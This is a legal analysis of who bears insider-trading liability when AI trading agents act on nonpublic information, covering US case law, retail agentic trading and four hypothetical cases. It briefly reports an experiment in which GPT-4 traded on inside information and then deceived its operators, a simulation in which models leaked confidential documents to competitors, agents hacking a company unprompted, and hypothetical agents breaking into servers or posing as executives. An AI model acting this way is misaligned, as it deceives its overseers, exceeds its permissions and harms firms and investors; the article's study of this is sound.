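# Who is liable when an AI agent trades on inside information

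## Insider-trading law and AI trading agents: the background

Insider trading is buying or selling shares or other securities on the basis of important information that the public lacks, when doing so breaches a duty. A typical example is a company director who buys the company's shares the week before news of a takeover comes out. The United States treats insider trading as a kind of fraud, while the European Union expressly prohibits it in its Market Abuse Regulation (MAR).

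Both bodies of law developed around people who learn a secret, know it is a secret, and trade on it anyway. By 2026, some trading decisions come from AI trading agents, AI systems that can place market orders without a person approving each one. Such an agent can find a secret that no human around it has read and trade on it. A court would then have to decide who is liable: the person who keeps the profit, the firm that ran the agent, the company that built the model, or nobody.

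### The American prohibition

No federal statute explicitly prohibits insider trading (Bondi and Wheatley, *The Law of Insider Trading*, 2023). Courts derived the prohibition from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a purchase or sale of securities, in breach of rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC wrote the relevant rule, Rule 10b-5, in 1942. It covers schemes to defraud, misleading statements, and any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit" on anyone, but it does not mention insider trading either (Manabat, *Artificial Insider*).

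In 1961 the SEC applied this general language to insiders, holding in *Cady, Roberts & Co.* that they must disclose what they know or forgo the trade. A federal appeals court adopted the same "disclose or abstain" rule in 1968. Because insider-trading law grew out of fraud law, the government has to show that a trade deceived somebody, not just that it was unfair, and much of the difficulty with AI agents comes from this requirement.

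Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, divide the violation into five elements:

1. A purchase or sale of securities. A shareholder who hears good news in confidence and decides not to sell has made no trade, and so has generally not broken the rule.
2. A trade "on the basis of" the information. For some courts it is enough that the trader was aware of the secret, while others want proof that the trader used it.
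3. Material nonpublic information, which EU law, with a definition of its own, calls inside information. Information is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important", in the Supreme Court's words. It stays nonpublic until it has spread broadly.
4. A breach of a duty of trust or confidence.
5. Scienter, the guilty state of mind: an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

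An investor may lawfully know more than everyone else. Bondi and Wheatley give the example of someone standing on a public road and counting the trucks that leave a warehouse to judge how well a product is selling. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, analysts may also combine many individually immaterial pieces of information into a material conclusion. Michael and colleagues observe that language models can amplify this kind of work because they find patterns across very large datasets. An agent that beats the market by reading more than any human could has therefore broken no rule. The problem arises when one of the pieces is itself a material secret that someone had a duty to keep.

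### Chiarella, O'Hagan and Dirks

Three Supreme Court decisions established where that duty comes from. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer. He identified takeover targets from documents that passed through the shop, bought their shares, and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because silence is fraud only when there is a duty to speak, and Chiarella had no relationship of trust with the shareholders who sold to him. The decision left in place the classical theory, under which a company's own insiders, such as its directors, officers and employees, owe a duty to its shareholders and commit fraud if they use the company's secrets to trade with those shareholders.

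The classical theory does not cover outsiders who steal a secret. *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) filled most of that gap. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover. He did not work on the deal and owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he bought the target's securities. The Court held that he could still be guilty because he had breached a duty to the source of the information. This is the misappropriation theory, and the SEC still brings cases of that general kind. *SEC sues over $2.7 million in alleged insider trades from partner's laptop* (Romero, 2026) describes a June 2026 complaint against a retired soccer player with no securities background and no access to deals. The SEC alleges that he took corporate secrets from his partner's unlocked work computer.

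*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) addresses tipping. Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, heard from a former officer of an insurance company that the company was a fraud. He told clients, who sold their shares. The Supreme Court found Dirks not liable. It held that a person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by disclosing the information and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Disclosure is a breach only if the insider gains some personal benefit from it. Dirks's informant wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing, so he had not breached his duty.

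As Bondi and Wheatley note, SEC Rule 14e-3 prohibits trading on inside information about a tender offer even if no one owed a fiduciary duty. A tender offer is a public offer to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Many takeovers take this form, but others are mergers on which the shareholders vote, and the ordinary duty requirement still applies to those.

### Civil and criminal cases

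One trade can lead to both a civil and a criminal case. The SEC brings civil cases, in which a court can forbid future violations, make the defendant give up the profit (disgorgement) and impose a penalty of up to three times that profit, but cannot impose a prison sentence. The Department of Justice brings criminal cases, either under Section 10(b) or under a separate securities-fraud statute. It must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the SEC need only show that its account is more likely true than not. The SEC can refer a matter to the department. According to Manabat, SEC staff deciding whether to do so weigh the size of the harm, what the defendant stood to gain, the defendant's specialized knowledge and any earlier offenses. The department can also open its own investigation.

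InvestmentNews' *Court bars EDGAR filing agent employee after insider trading guilty plea* (2026) gives an example of both. The defendant worked for a company that submits other companies' documents to EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. He and a co-conspirator traded on filings that were not yet public, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy. On November 9, 2026, a federal judge in New York also entered a civil judgment against him, and the SEC recovered more than $500,000. His job was much like Chiarella's, but Chiarella's defense has been much harder to use since *O'Hagan*.

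### The parts of a trading agent and the people around it

A trading agent is a language model with software around it. The model takes in text and produces text, an ability it acquired largely by predicting the next word across enormous quantities of writing. What it absorbed is stored in its numerical parameters, where nobody can look it up as they would a document. The software adds instructions that set out the agent's task and limits, sources it can search (such as news, prices, company folders or a mailbox), a memory that keeps notes between sessions, and a tool that sends orders to the market.

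If the instructions ask for undervalued shares, the model writes a search request, and the software runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then usually writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, followed by an order in a format that the order tool accepts. The tool sends the order to a broker. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, see this connection to the broker as the decisive change, because it turns a system that only generates text into one that can act for its user.

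Inside information can influence an AI agent's trade in two ways. It may be in the text the model is processing at the time, because someone supplied it or a search returned it, or it may have been in the training data and left some trace in the model's parameters. If someone kept the logs, there is usually a record of information that was in the text, but there may be no record of information that came from training.

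An AI agent's trades involve several parties. The developer built the model or the trading software around it. The deployer is the firm or person who runs the agent and for whom it trades. Data suppliers provide the information it reads, and a broker carries out its orders. One business can fill more than one role. For example, a hedge fund that trains its own model is both developer and deployer.

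### Agent trading at retail brokers in 2026

Professional firms have traded by algorithm for decades, but AI agents reached ordinary customers in 2026. On May 27 the American broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, at first to trade only shares. The agent can spend only the money in that account. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI systems to outside applications. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Grok among the compatible systems. It also warns that an agent "can place trades without your confirmation" if the customer has asked it to act without approval. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July but were largely experimenting.

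That version required some technical skill. On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app. A customer sets one up by choosing a name, a model and some limits. The customer approves each trade by default but can switch approval off. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that the customer bears any loss even then. A planned feature called Loops will repeat a standing instruction around the clock, such as to look for opportunities. Customers can also subscribe to data from eleven outside companies, including satellite images, trades by members of Congress, and social media chatter.

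Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at about 29 million customers, more than 150,000 of whom had already opened agentic accounts. Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but in Robinhood's own announcement the figure is for uses of its tools, which would include requests for a price or a balance. The number of orders is probably far smaller.

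Roberts says that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, adds ThinkMarkets and IG, along with MetaQuotes and Spotware, which supply trading platforms to much of the industry. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 supervisory report and warns that they could act without human approval or go beyond what a user intended.

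None of these services supplies inside information. But an agent that a customer connects to a brokerage account can also be connected to other things, such as a work mailbox.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Rule 10b-5 makes fraud unlawful "for any person" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.10b-5 Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). The Exchange Act's definition of a person includes human beings, companies and governments, so a company can be a defendant even though it has no mind of its own. An AI system has no such status. It cannot answer a lawsuit, owns nothing that it could forfeit, and cannot be imprisoned. Manabat likewise contrasts humans, who face civil and criminal penalties, with AI systems, which do not.

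So any liability has to fall on a person or a firm, and the next question is attribution, which means treating one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's for legal purposes. Michael and colleagues would set aside the abstract question of whether a machine can commit insider trading and ask whether people and firms have designed systems that foreseeably let inside information influence trades. This approach is sensible as advice to clients, but it does not settle liability for fraud, because foreseeability is closer to negligence and Rule 10b-5 requires scienter.

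As of July 2026, Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model, and Manabat found no statute or SEC rule written for it. In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress said that legal responsibility among brokers, AI developers and retail investors was uncertain, and asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade. In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company without human instruction, Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could take the place of scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. The five elements are settled law, apart from the disagreements among courts, but no court has yet decided how they apply to a purchase that no human chose.

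### Four cases

The invented cases below involve the same trade but differ in the facts behind it, which makes the elements easier to test. In each case, an agent buys 10,000 shares of a company at $40 and sells them at $52 after a takeover bid for the company becomes public, for a profit of $120,000. No person approves either order.

- Case 1: An employee of an investment firm has a confidential memo about the planned bid. Knowing what it is, the employee gives it to the firm's trading agent, which buys the shares.
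- Case 2: The firm has instructed its agent not to use confidential information. While searching a shared drive the agent finds the memo, and it buys the shares. No human reads the memo.
- Case 3: The firm's deal documents, the memo among them, were part of the model's training data. No document is before the model when it trades.
- Case 4: A retail customer has connected an agent to a brokerage account and to a work mailbox. The agent reads an email about the bid, which the customer has not opened, and buys the shares in the customer's account.

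If the SEC won a civil case against whoever made the $120,000 profit, that defendant could have to give up the profit and pay a penalty of up to $360,000.

Case 1 is the closest to ordinary insider trading because a person knew the secret and passed it on, though even here the employee may never have asked for this particular purchase. Case 2 has a precedent in a 2024 experiment, recounted by Manabat, by the AI safety organization Apollo Research. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a trading agent in a simulation, traded on inside information and then deceived its operators about it. In Case 3, it may be impossible to establish whether the memo had any effect, because the model might have picked the same shares from public data. Case 4 resembles the SEC's complaint about the unlocked laptop, except that the man in that complaint allegedly knew the secrets he was trading on, whereas the customer in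 Case 4 had gained $120,000 before reading anything.

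## Whose duty is breached when an agent finds the information

American law treats insider trading as fraud, so in each of the four cases a court would ask which person or firm owed a duty of trust or confidence, to whom, and which act breached it.

A duty of confidence is easy to acquire. Under SEC rules, one exists whenever a person agrees to keep information in confidence. In the SEC's case against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recognized three possible sources of his duty to his employer (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2023). They were Medivation's insider-trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, and the fact that the company had entrusted him with confidential information. Any one of them was enough to send the question of breach to a jury.

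So somebody in each of the four cases almost certainly owed a duty, but the breach is harder to identify. In a misappropriation case such as James O'Hagan's, the fraud is trading on information held in confidence without telling its owner. The Supreme Court noted in *O'Hagan* that someone who tells the owner they plan to trade deceives nobody and so commits no securities fraud, though they may still be liable under state law for disloyalty. This reasoning assumes the person knew they had something to disclose.

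### The duty in each of the four cases

Suppose the bidder gave the memo to the investment firm in confidence. In Case 1, the employee owes a duty to the firm, and both owe a duty to the bidder. The employee, who knows what the memo is, breaches the duty to the bidder by giving the memo to an agent that trades without telling the bidder. The agent chose the trade order, but that hardly matters here. The bidder is a more obvious victim than the firm because the firm receives the profit.

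In Case 2 the firm owes the bidder the same duty, and its agent has used the memo in a way that a promise of confidence forbids. The bidder may well be able to sue for breach of contract. Fraud would be harder to prove, because the test in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is whether the defendant "knowingly misappropriated" the information. Nobody at the firm knew that the memo had reached the agent, so nobody was concealing anything from the bidder.

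The memo's presence on the firm's own drive does not help the SEC either. In *SEC v. Rorech* (2010), the SEC could show only that a bank employee's colleagues allegedly had inside information, and there was no evidence that the bank's internal barriers had failed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Panuwat that this kind of access alone does not prove a guilty state of mind. In Case 2, unlike in *Rorech*, the SEC could use the agent's search log to show that the memo reached the decision-maker, but the decision-maker was software, which owes no duty to anyone.

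The SEC could instead argue that the breach happened earlier, when somebody gave the agent access to the drive. Michael and colleagues see a risk for firms whose employees know, or consciously avoid knowing, that a model can use inside information in breach of a duty. That could describe an employee who knew the drive was full of deal documents. In Case 2 as described, though, the firm had told the agent not to use confidential information, so giving it access looks more like carelessness than deceit.

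In Case 4 the customer owes the duty to the employer. Panuwat's agreement, which was probably typical, required him to keep the company's information "in strictest confidence" and use it only for the company's benefit. The agent's purchase benefits the customer instead. Connecting a work mailbox to an outside agent may itself break the employer's rules, but a customer who has not opened the email has not knowingly taken anything from the employer to trade on.

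But the customer may have trouble proving that. Panuwat also argued that nothing showed he had read the email central to his case. Judge William Orrick held that a jury could easily infer that he had, since the email went to his work address while he was employed there. Orrick also rejected the argument that the SEC should have checked forensically. An agent that buys shares minutes after an email arrives leaves the same pattern of evidence as a customer who read it. The customer's best defense could be the mail server's record that the message was unopened, along with the agent's own logs.

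Case 3 has a human act that Case 2 lacks, because somebody assembled the training data. Michael and colleagues point out that a confidentiality agreement may forbid using deal information to obtain any financial benefit, so training a trading model on the deal documents might breach it before the model traded. *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, an article by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, describes the theory that training is itself a misuse of inside information as untested. If the person who chose the data knew that it included deal documents, the SEC could point to a knowing act, but it would still have to connect that act to a purchase made perhaps months later.

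If the bid is a tender offer, SEC Rule 14e-3 removes the need to prove a breach of duty in all four cases. The rule still requires that the trader knew or had reason to know that the information was nonpublic and came from the bidder, the target or someone working for them. Case 1 therefore becomes even easier to prove, but establishing knowledge remains a problem in the other three.

### An agent that breaks in

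The agents in Cases 2 and 4 used access that a person had given them. An agent might instead break into a system whose owner has no relationship with the deployer. The main precedent for this situation is *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a decision by Judge Cabranes of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, put $42,500 into a new brokerage account. On October 17 a hacker, who the SEC alleged was Dorozhko, got into the server of a company that was about to publish IMS Health's quarterly results and downloaded them at 2:15 p.m. At 2:52 Dorozhko began spending almost all the money in the account on IMS put options, which gain value when a share price falls. The results came out after the market closed and were 28% below analysts' expectations. The next morning the shares fell from $29.56 to $21.20, and Dorozhko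 sold the options within six minutes of the opening for a profit of $286,456.59.

The district court refused to freeze the money. It read the Supreme Court's decisions, including *Chiarella* and *O'Hagan*, as requiring a breach of fiduciary duty for every deceptive device. Dorozhko was an outsider who owed no such duty to IMS or to the company that ran the server. The court said the hack might have broken other laws but was not securities fraud.

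The Second Circuit disagreed. Judge Cabranes reasoned that the Supreme Court's cases had all concerned silence, which is fraudulent only when there is a duty to speak. Lying is different, because people must not mislead each other even when they owe each other no special duty. A hacker who impersonates someone to get information therefore commits a deception, which can be fraud even without such a duty. The court was less sure about a hacker who exploits a weakness in the code, which might be "mere theft". It sent the case back to the district court to decide which kind of hack had occurred.

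The court never decided that question in a contested ruling. Dorozhko did not oppose the SEC's motion for judgment, and the court ordered him to pay about $580,000 (SEC, 2010). Other appeals courts need not follow the Second Circuit. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit had written that a scheme is deceptive only if it breaches some duty of candid disclosure.

Under the distinction in *Dorozhko*, a lot depends on how the agent gets the information. An agent that finds an executive's password and logs in as that executive gives a false identity. An agent that requests a file from a badly configured server, and receives it because the server doesn't check who is asking, has arguably made no misrepresentation. An agent looking for any route to the file might try both, so the deployer's exposure could depend on which one worked.

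Someone must also be responsible for the deception in a false login. A deployer who tells an agent to get into the server is in much the same position as Dorozhko. But if the agent breaks in unprompted, the deployer has not knowingly misled anyone. Under *Dorozhko*, deception can substitute for a breach of duty, but liability still requires a guilty state of mind. Manabat finds it hard to imagine a Rule 10b-5 case over an autonomous system's hacking and trading, partly because the SEC has committed itself to traditional insider-trading cases, but expects that some other liability under the securities laws would probably follow.

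### An agent that tips another agent

Suppose an agent at Firm A, which holds the memo, sends its contents to an agent at Firm B, and Firm B's agent buys the shares. Manabat describes similar leaks in a 2025 simulation study, in which the AI developer Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. When a model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, many models passed sensitive documents to a competitor at least some of the time. The researchers wrote the prompts to imply that the harmful act was the only way to protect the model's goal, so the results are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use. Manabat suggests that such a leak could lead to liability for tipping, but the *Dirks* test fits it poorly.

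The leak was a breach under *Dirks* only if the tipper gained personally. A tipper can gain money, a better reputation that will lead to future earnings, or the satisfaction of making a gift to a friend or relative who trades. Because an AI agent has no earnings or relatives, a court could look instead for a benefit to Firm A. It might find one if the two agents regularly exchanged tips and Firm A profited from those it received. If the leak went only one way, Firm A gained nothing and lost the exclusive use of a valuable secret.

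The tipper's knowledge is another obstacle. Michael and colleagues cite *SEC v. Obus* (2012), in which the Second Circuit held that a tipper must understand that the disclosure would violate a confidence, but need not know its exact legal character. If no one at Firm A knew about the message, no one there had that understanding.

The SEC must also show that Firm B knew or should have known about the breach. It could argue that Firm B should have known if, for example, Firm B let its agent act on messages from other firms' systems and one arrived marked confidential. But if nobody at Firm A benefited, there was no breach to discover, however careless Firm B was. The SEC would have a stronger case if Firm B's agent had obtained the memo by posing as a Firm A employee, because the false identity might count as deception under *Dorozhko*, which does not require a personal benefit.

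### An agent that trades a different company's shares

An agent that reads about a bid for one company may calculate that a similar company's shares will rise too, and buy them. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and the SEC accused Panuwat of it.

On August 18, 2016, Medivation's chief executive told Panuwat and twelve colleagues by email that Pfizer badly wanted to buy the company, and gave a price and a timetable. Seven minutes later, Panuwat began buying options on Incyte, another mid-sized cancer-drug company, that would pay off if its shares rose. When the Pfizer deal became public four days later, Incyte's shares closed up 7.7%. The SEC put his profit at $107,066.

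Panuwat argued that news about Medivation was not material to Incyte, since the two companies made different drugs and neither saw the other as a competitor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left that question to the jury. Analysts had repeatedly linked the companies because few similar ones were left to buy, so a reasonable investor might have considered the news important to Incyte's value. On the question of duty, Medivation's policy barred trading in its own securities or those of "another publicly-traded company, including" its significant competitors, customers and partners. The judge read the list after "including" as examples, so a jury could find that the policy covered Incyte.

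The SEC's *Jury Returns Verdict Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading* (2024) reports that the jury found for the agency that April after an eight-day trial. According to the law firm Freshfields, the judge then imposed the maximum penalty of $321,197.40, three times the profit.

The theory may not survive the appeal, which the Ninth Circuit heard on June 11, 2026. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and asked whether a written policy should override a general duty that arises from being trusted with information. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more skeptical of the defense. The judges had not ruled when Akin Gump wrote. If they uphold the verdict, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to recognize shadow trading,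 according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

VanDyke's question affects which securities an agent can lawfully trade. If a general duty is enough, it covers any security the agent buys using the information. If the written policy controls, the same purchase could be a breach at one firm and lawful at another with a narrower policy. Michael and colleagues advise firms not to assume that the risk is limited to the company that supplied the information, though they acknowledge that the current SEC may have less interest in shadow trading. Blocking an agent from trading the takeover target would not stop it from buying securities of a closely comparable company, and an agent that can compare thousands of companies is well equipped to find one.

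### Secrets the agent reads and forecasts it makes

An agent can also predict a takeover without reading confidential information. Suppose it studies satellite images, credit-card spending data and public filings, and estimates a 60% chance of a bid. The estimate is not public, and investors would surely want it. The deployer may still trade on it, because the agent worked it out and nobody disclosed it in confidence. If a director of the target had supplied the same estimate, the trade could be illegal. American law thus treats inside information fed into a model differently from a forecast the model produces, and a recital to the EU's MAR draws a similar line. Gesmer Updegrove warns that a model's inferences can be "the economic equivalent of insider knowledge", but economic equivalence alone does not create a duty to anyone.

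The same principle underlies the mosaic theory, and some of the pieces in a mosaic may be nonpublic. Michael and colleagues give two conditions for using a nonpublic piece: it must not be material, and it must not carry a restriction that would make trading on it improper. If both conditions are met, there is no limit on how valuable the analyst's conclusion may be.

But a mosaic may not be safe to trade on if even one piece is both material and nonpublic. The Supreme Court judges whether merger news is material by how probable the deal is and how much it would matter to the company. Suppose a bid would add $12 to the share price, as in the four cases, and the price would otherwise stay at $40. A 60% chance of a bid is then worth $7.20 a share. If the agent next reads the confidential memo and raises its estimate to 95%, the chance is worth $11.40. The memo can therefore be material even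 though it only confirms what the agent already thought likely. In *United States v. Contorinis* (2012), the Second Circuit held that an insider's information can be material and nonpublic even if it matches rumors in the press, because it is more reliable.

The trader can still be liable despite the lawful research. If a court asks only whether the trader was aware of inside information, it doesn't matter how little the memo added. But the defendant can offer the research as the real reason for the trade if the court requires proof that the trader used the inside information.

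If one model reads the memo and passes on only a score, such as "takeover likelihood: high", the score still reveals the secret, and calling it a forecast does not make trading on it lawful. Michael and colleagues warn of a less obvious case, in which agents put material from several deals into a shared knowledge base and a model working on one deal draws on confidential information from another. An agent might also combine hundreds of client documents, none of them material alone, to predict a bid confidently. The mosaic theory would protect that prediction if the documents were unrestricted, but client documents often carry restrictions.

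Case 3 is the hardest to classify. The model was trained on the memo, and months later it produced what looks like an ordinary forecast. By then the memo might have been too old to be material, although in Case 3 the bid was still secret. As Gesmer Updegrove notes, models do not record which training data influenced a particular output, so the firm may be unable to show that the forecast came from public data alone.

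## Awareness and use: when a trade is "on the basis of" information

Since the 1990s, American appeals courts have disagreed about when a trade is "on the basis of" inside information. Some apply a test of knowing possession, also called awareness, and others require use, meaning that the information helped to cause the trade. The Supreme Court has never chosen between the two tests. The EU's MAR presumes use.

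With human traders, the choice between awareness and use often makes little difference, because people who know about a takeover bid tend to act on it. Nelson (2025) notes in *Scienter Potentia Est* that lawyers often prove both with similar evidence, such as a purchase right after a phone call. With a trading agent, one can occur without the other. In Case 2, the memo probably caused the purchase, but no person knew about the memo.

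### Teicher, Adler and Smith

Victor Teicher ran an investment firm that bet on takeovers. From December 1985 to March 1986, Michael David, a lawyer at Paul Weiss, regularly told him which companies the law firm's clients were thinking of buying. Other tips came from a confidential list at the investment bank Drexel. After one of these tips, Teicher bought 23,900 shares of Republic Airlines and made $80,000. A jury convicted him and Ross Frankel, a Drexel analyst. The trial judge had told the jurors that the government did not have to prove the two men traded because of the information, only that they knowingly possessed it when they traded. Both men argued on appeal that this instruction allowed a conviction for trades made purely on public information.

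In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Teicher* (1993), Judge Altimari gave several reasons for favoring a knowing possession standard. Section 10(b) requires only a loose link between the deception and the trade, since the deception need only occur "in connection with" it. A person with a duty of confidence must disclose the information or abstain from trading, whatever their motive. A trader also cannot set knowledge aside, because information "can not lay idle in the human brain". Someone who knows about a bid might change a planned trade, or go ahead with one that the public news no longer supports, and a court would struggle to tell which had happened.

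Altimari then left the question open, because no reasonable jury could have believed that these professionals had ignored tips they knew were material and stolen. According to Nelson, *U.S. v. Royer* (2008) made knowing possession the binding standard in the Second Circuit.

The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* (1998). Harvey Pegram was a founder and director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. The SEC alleged that at a board meeting on September 14, 1989, he learned that the company's largest customer would cut most or all of its orders. He sold 20,000 shares over the following two weeks. When the company announced the problem in October, the price fell from $3.63 to $2.63, and the SEC calculated that he had avoided a loss of $17,625. Pegram said he had planned the sale before the meeting, to buy a truck for his son's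 business. He had asked the company's lawyer for approval in August, and he sold only about 2% of his shares.

The Eleventh Circuit held that the SEC must prove use, since a person can trade while knowing a secret without defrauding anyone. But it made use easier to prove by holding that when an insider trades while in possession of inside information, "a strong inference arises" that the insider used it, which the insider can try to rebut. Pegram's evidence was strong, but the court sent the case back for a jury to decide, because the news might have hastened his sale or lowered the price he would accept. The SEC's *Richard F. Adler, et al* (2000) reports that a judge eventually entered injunctions against Pegram and two other defendants.

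*Smith* was a criminal case. Richard Smith ran North American sales for PDA Engineering, according to the SEC (1999). In June 1993 he knew that revenue for April and May was about $2 million below expectations. He sold more than 85,000 shares, some of them short (selling shares he did not own, hoping to buy them later for less). He explained in a voicemail that he was shorting the stock because he knew it would fall. After the company published its results in August, the price dropped by about 38%. Smith avoided a loss of roughly $150,000 and made about $50,000 on the short sales.

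In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit required proof that the trader "actually used" the information. The judges reasoned that someone who knows a secret but does not use it has no advantage over the person on the other side of the trade. They declined to adopt the inference from *Adler* because the Constitution does not let a court shift the burden of persuasion to a criminal defendant. Prosecutors can still prove use with circumstantial evidence. The court gave the example of a first-time investor who learns a secret and the next day puts a large sum into long-shot options. The court upheld Smith's conviction because the trial judge had told the jury to convict only if he sold because of the information.

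Even under the use test, a trader with both a legitimate and an illegitimate motive can be liable. In *SEC v. Lipson* (2002), which Nelson discusses, the defendant said he had sold shares under an estate plan to give his son cash. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that a legitimate purpose "would not sanitize the illegitimate one".

Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, cite two later decisions that require use. The Eighth Circuit held in *United States v. Anderson* (2008) that the government must prove the defendant "actually used the information". The Eleventh Circuit followed *Adler* in *Fried v. Stiefel Laboratories* (2016). Neither court relied on the rule the SEC wrote in 2000 to end the disagreement.

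### Rule 10b5-1 and the end of Chevron deference

In a footnote to *Adler*, the Eleventh Circuit suggested that the SEC could adopt a knowing possession test by regulation if the use test hampered enforcement too much. The SEC did so two years later. Under the current Rule 10b5-1(b) (eCFR, *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*), a trade is on the basis of inside information if "the person making the purchase or sale was aware" of it at the time.

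In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC defended the awareness standard as common sense, arguing that a trader who is aware of inside information when deciding "inevitably makes use of" it. Some commenters wanted awareness to create only a presumption of use, and others wanted a general defense for traders who could show they had not used the information. The SEC rejected both proposals because it wanted a clear rule, and offered a short list of specific defenses instead. It added that scienter remained a separate requirement.

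Critics doubt that the SEC had the authority to define trading "on the basis of" information as trading while aware of it. Section 10(b) covers only manipulation and deception, and under *Adler* and *Smith* a person can trade while aware of a secret without deceiving anyone. The SEC could once appeal to Chevron deference, the principle that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court abandoned that principle in 2024. Jacobs and Dillon (2023) had already suggested that a trend against deference might lead courts to reconsider whether liability requires use of the information or only knowing possession. Axelrod and Engelmyer argue that judges may now interpret Section 10(b) for themselves and prefer the use standard.

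The effect of ending Chevron deference will probably vary by circuit. In New York, *Teicher* and *Royer* independently support the knowing possession standard, so it could survive without Rule 10b5-1. The Eighth and Eleventh Circuits required use of the information even while Chevron deference was in force. The change matters most where an appeals court has no firm precedent.

The SEC can reply that Congress gave it the job of filling in the details, since Section 10(b) prohibits deceptive devices that violate "such rules and regulations as the Commission may prescribe". Judges may also still give weight to an agency's view if they find it well reasoned and consistent. The SEC's record on consistency was weak in *Adler*, because in 1971 it had required that the information be a factor in the decision to trade, and in 1978 it dropped that requirement without explanation. But awareness has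 now been its written rule for more than 25 years.

### What "aware" could mean for a model

The SEC did not define "aware", and Nelson expects courts to keep disagreeing about whether it means more than possession. In *SEC v. MacDonald* (1983), the First Circuit looked for actual knowledge of the information and knowledge that it was undisclosed and material. A court applying the word to a model could ask whether the information was available to the model when it chose the trade, which depends on where the information was. The court would not have to decide whether the model is conscious.

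- **In the text before the model.** This is the closest match to human awareness. A memo in that text is at least available to every later step. But a model may give almost no weight to one paragraph in a 300-page input. The logs would show that the paragraph was there, not that it mattered.
- **In a store that the agent could search but did not.** This resembles a filing cabinet that an employee never opened, and in *Rorech* and *Panuwat* the courts did not treat access alone as proof of a guilty state of mind. Partial results are harder to classify. If a search returns only a file name, and the name includes both the target and the word "offer", the agent has the important part of the secret without opening the file.
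- **In the agent's memory.** Notes from an earlier session affect the model only when the software loads them into its text. The difficulty is that a note can lose its source. "Expect a bid for this company by June" keeps the valuable part of the memo and drops the fact that it was confidential. A person who read only that note might not know that the information was nonpublic, as *MacDonald* requires.
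- **In the trained parameters.** Here no document is in front of the model at all. If the model could recite the memo on request, the SEC could argue that the model possessed it. Even so, the ability to recite a document when asked does not show that the document played any part in a particular trade.

Under the use test, the question is whether the trade would have been the same without the information. Experts might try to answer it by re-running the model without the memo that contained the information, although removing a memo from a search result is far easier than removing it from training.

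### The "person making the purchase" in each of the four cases

Even if a court accepted that a model can be aware, Rule 10b5-1(b) concerns the awareness of "the person making the purchase or sale", and an AI agent is not a person. That person is most naturally the deployer, whose money and account the agent uses. Other parts of the rule support this reading because they show that the purchaser need not be whoever chose the trade. One defense covers someone who tells another person to buy "for the instructing person's account", and treats the resulting trade as the instructing person's purchase. Another distinguishes a company from "the individual making the investment decision" on its behalf.

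The phrase is hard to apply to anyone else, except an employee who uses the agent as a tool, as in Case 1. That employee arguably makes the purchase together with the firm, much as if the employee had typed the order. The broker only carries out the order. A developer normally has no account and gives no instruction, so it would qualify only if it traded for itself or managed the customer's money through the agent. No court has yet ruled on this reading of the text.

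In Case 1 the SEC could satisfy both tests, because the employee knew about the bid and the purchase followed soon after the agent received the memo. If the firm argued that there was also a lawful reason to buy the shares, *Lipson* suggests that this reason would not cancel the unlawful one. Prosecutors would have to prove use without the inference from *Adler*, but the employee's decision to give a confidential memo to a trading agent is good evidence of what the employee intended.

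The SEC can normally prove awareness more easily than use, but Case 2 reverses this. No person was aware, so the SEC would need a court to attribute the agent's reading of the memo to the firm. The search log, however, might provide evidence of use by showing that the agent retrieved the memo just before the order.

The SEC still could not win under *Adler* or *Smith* by proving only that the information caused the trade. Both courts required the government to prove that the defendant used the information as well as knew it, and they based the use requirement on the need for an intent to defraud. A court that held the firm liable because its software used a memo nobody had read would be letting use replace knowledge, although the use requirement was meant to protect defendants.

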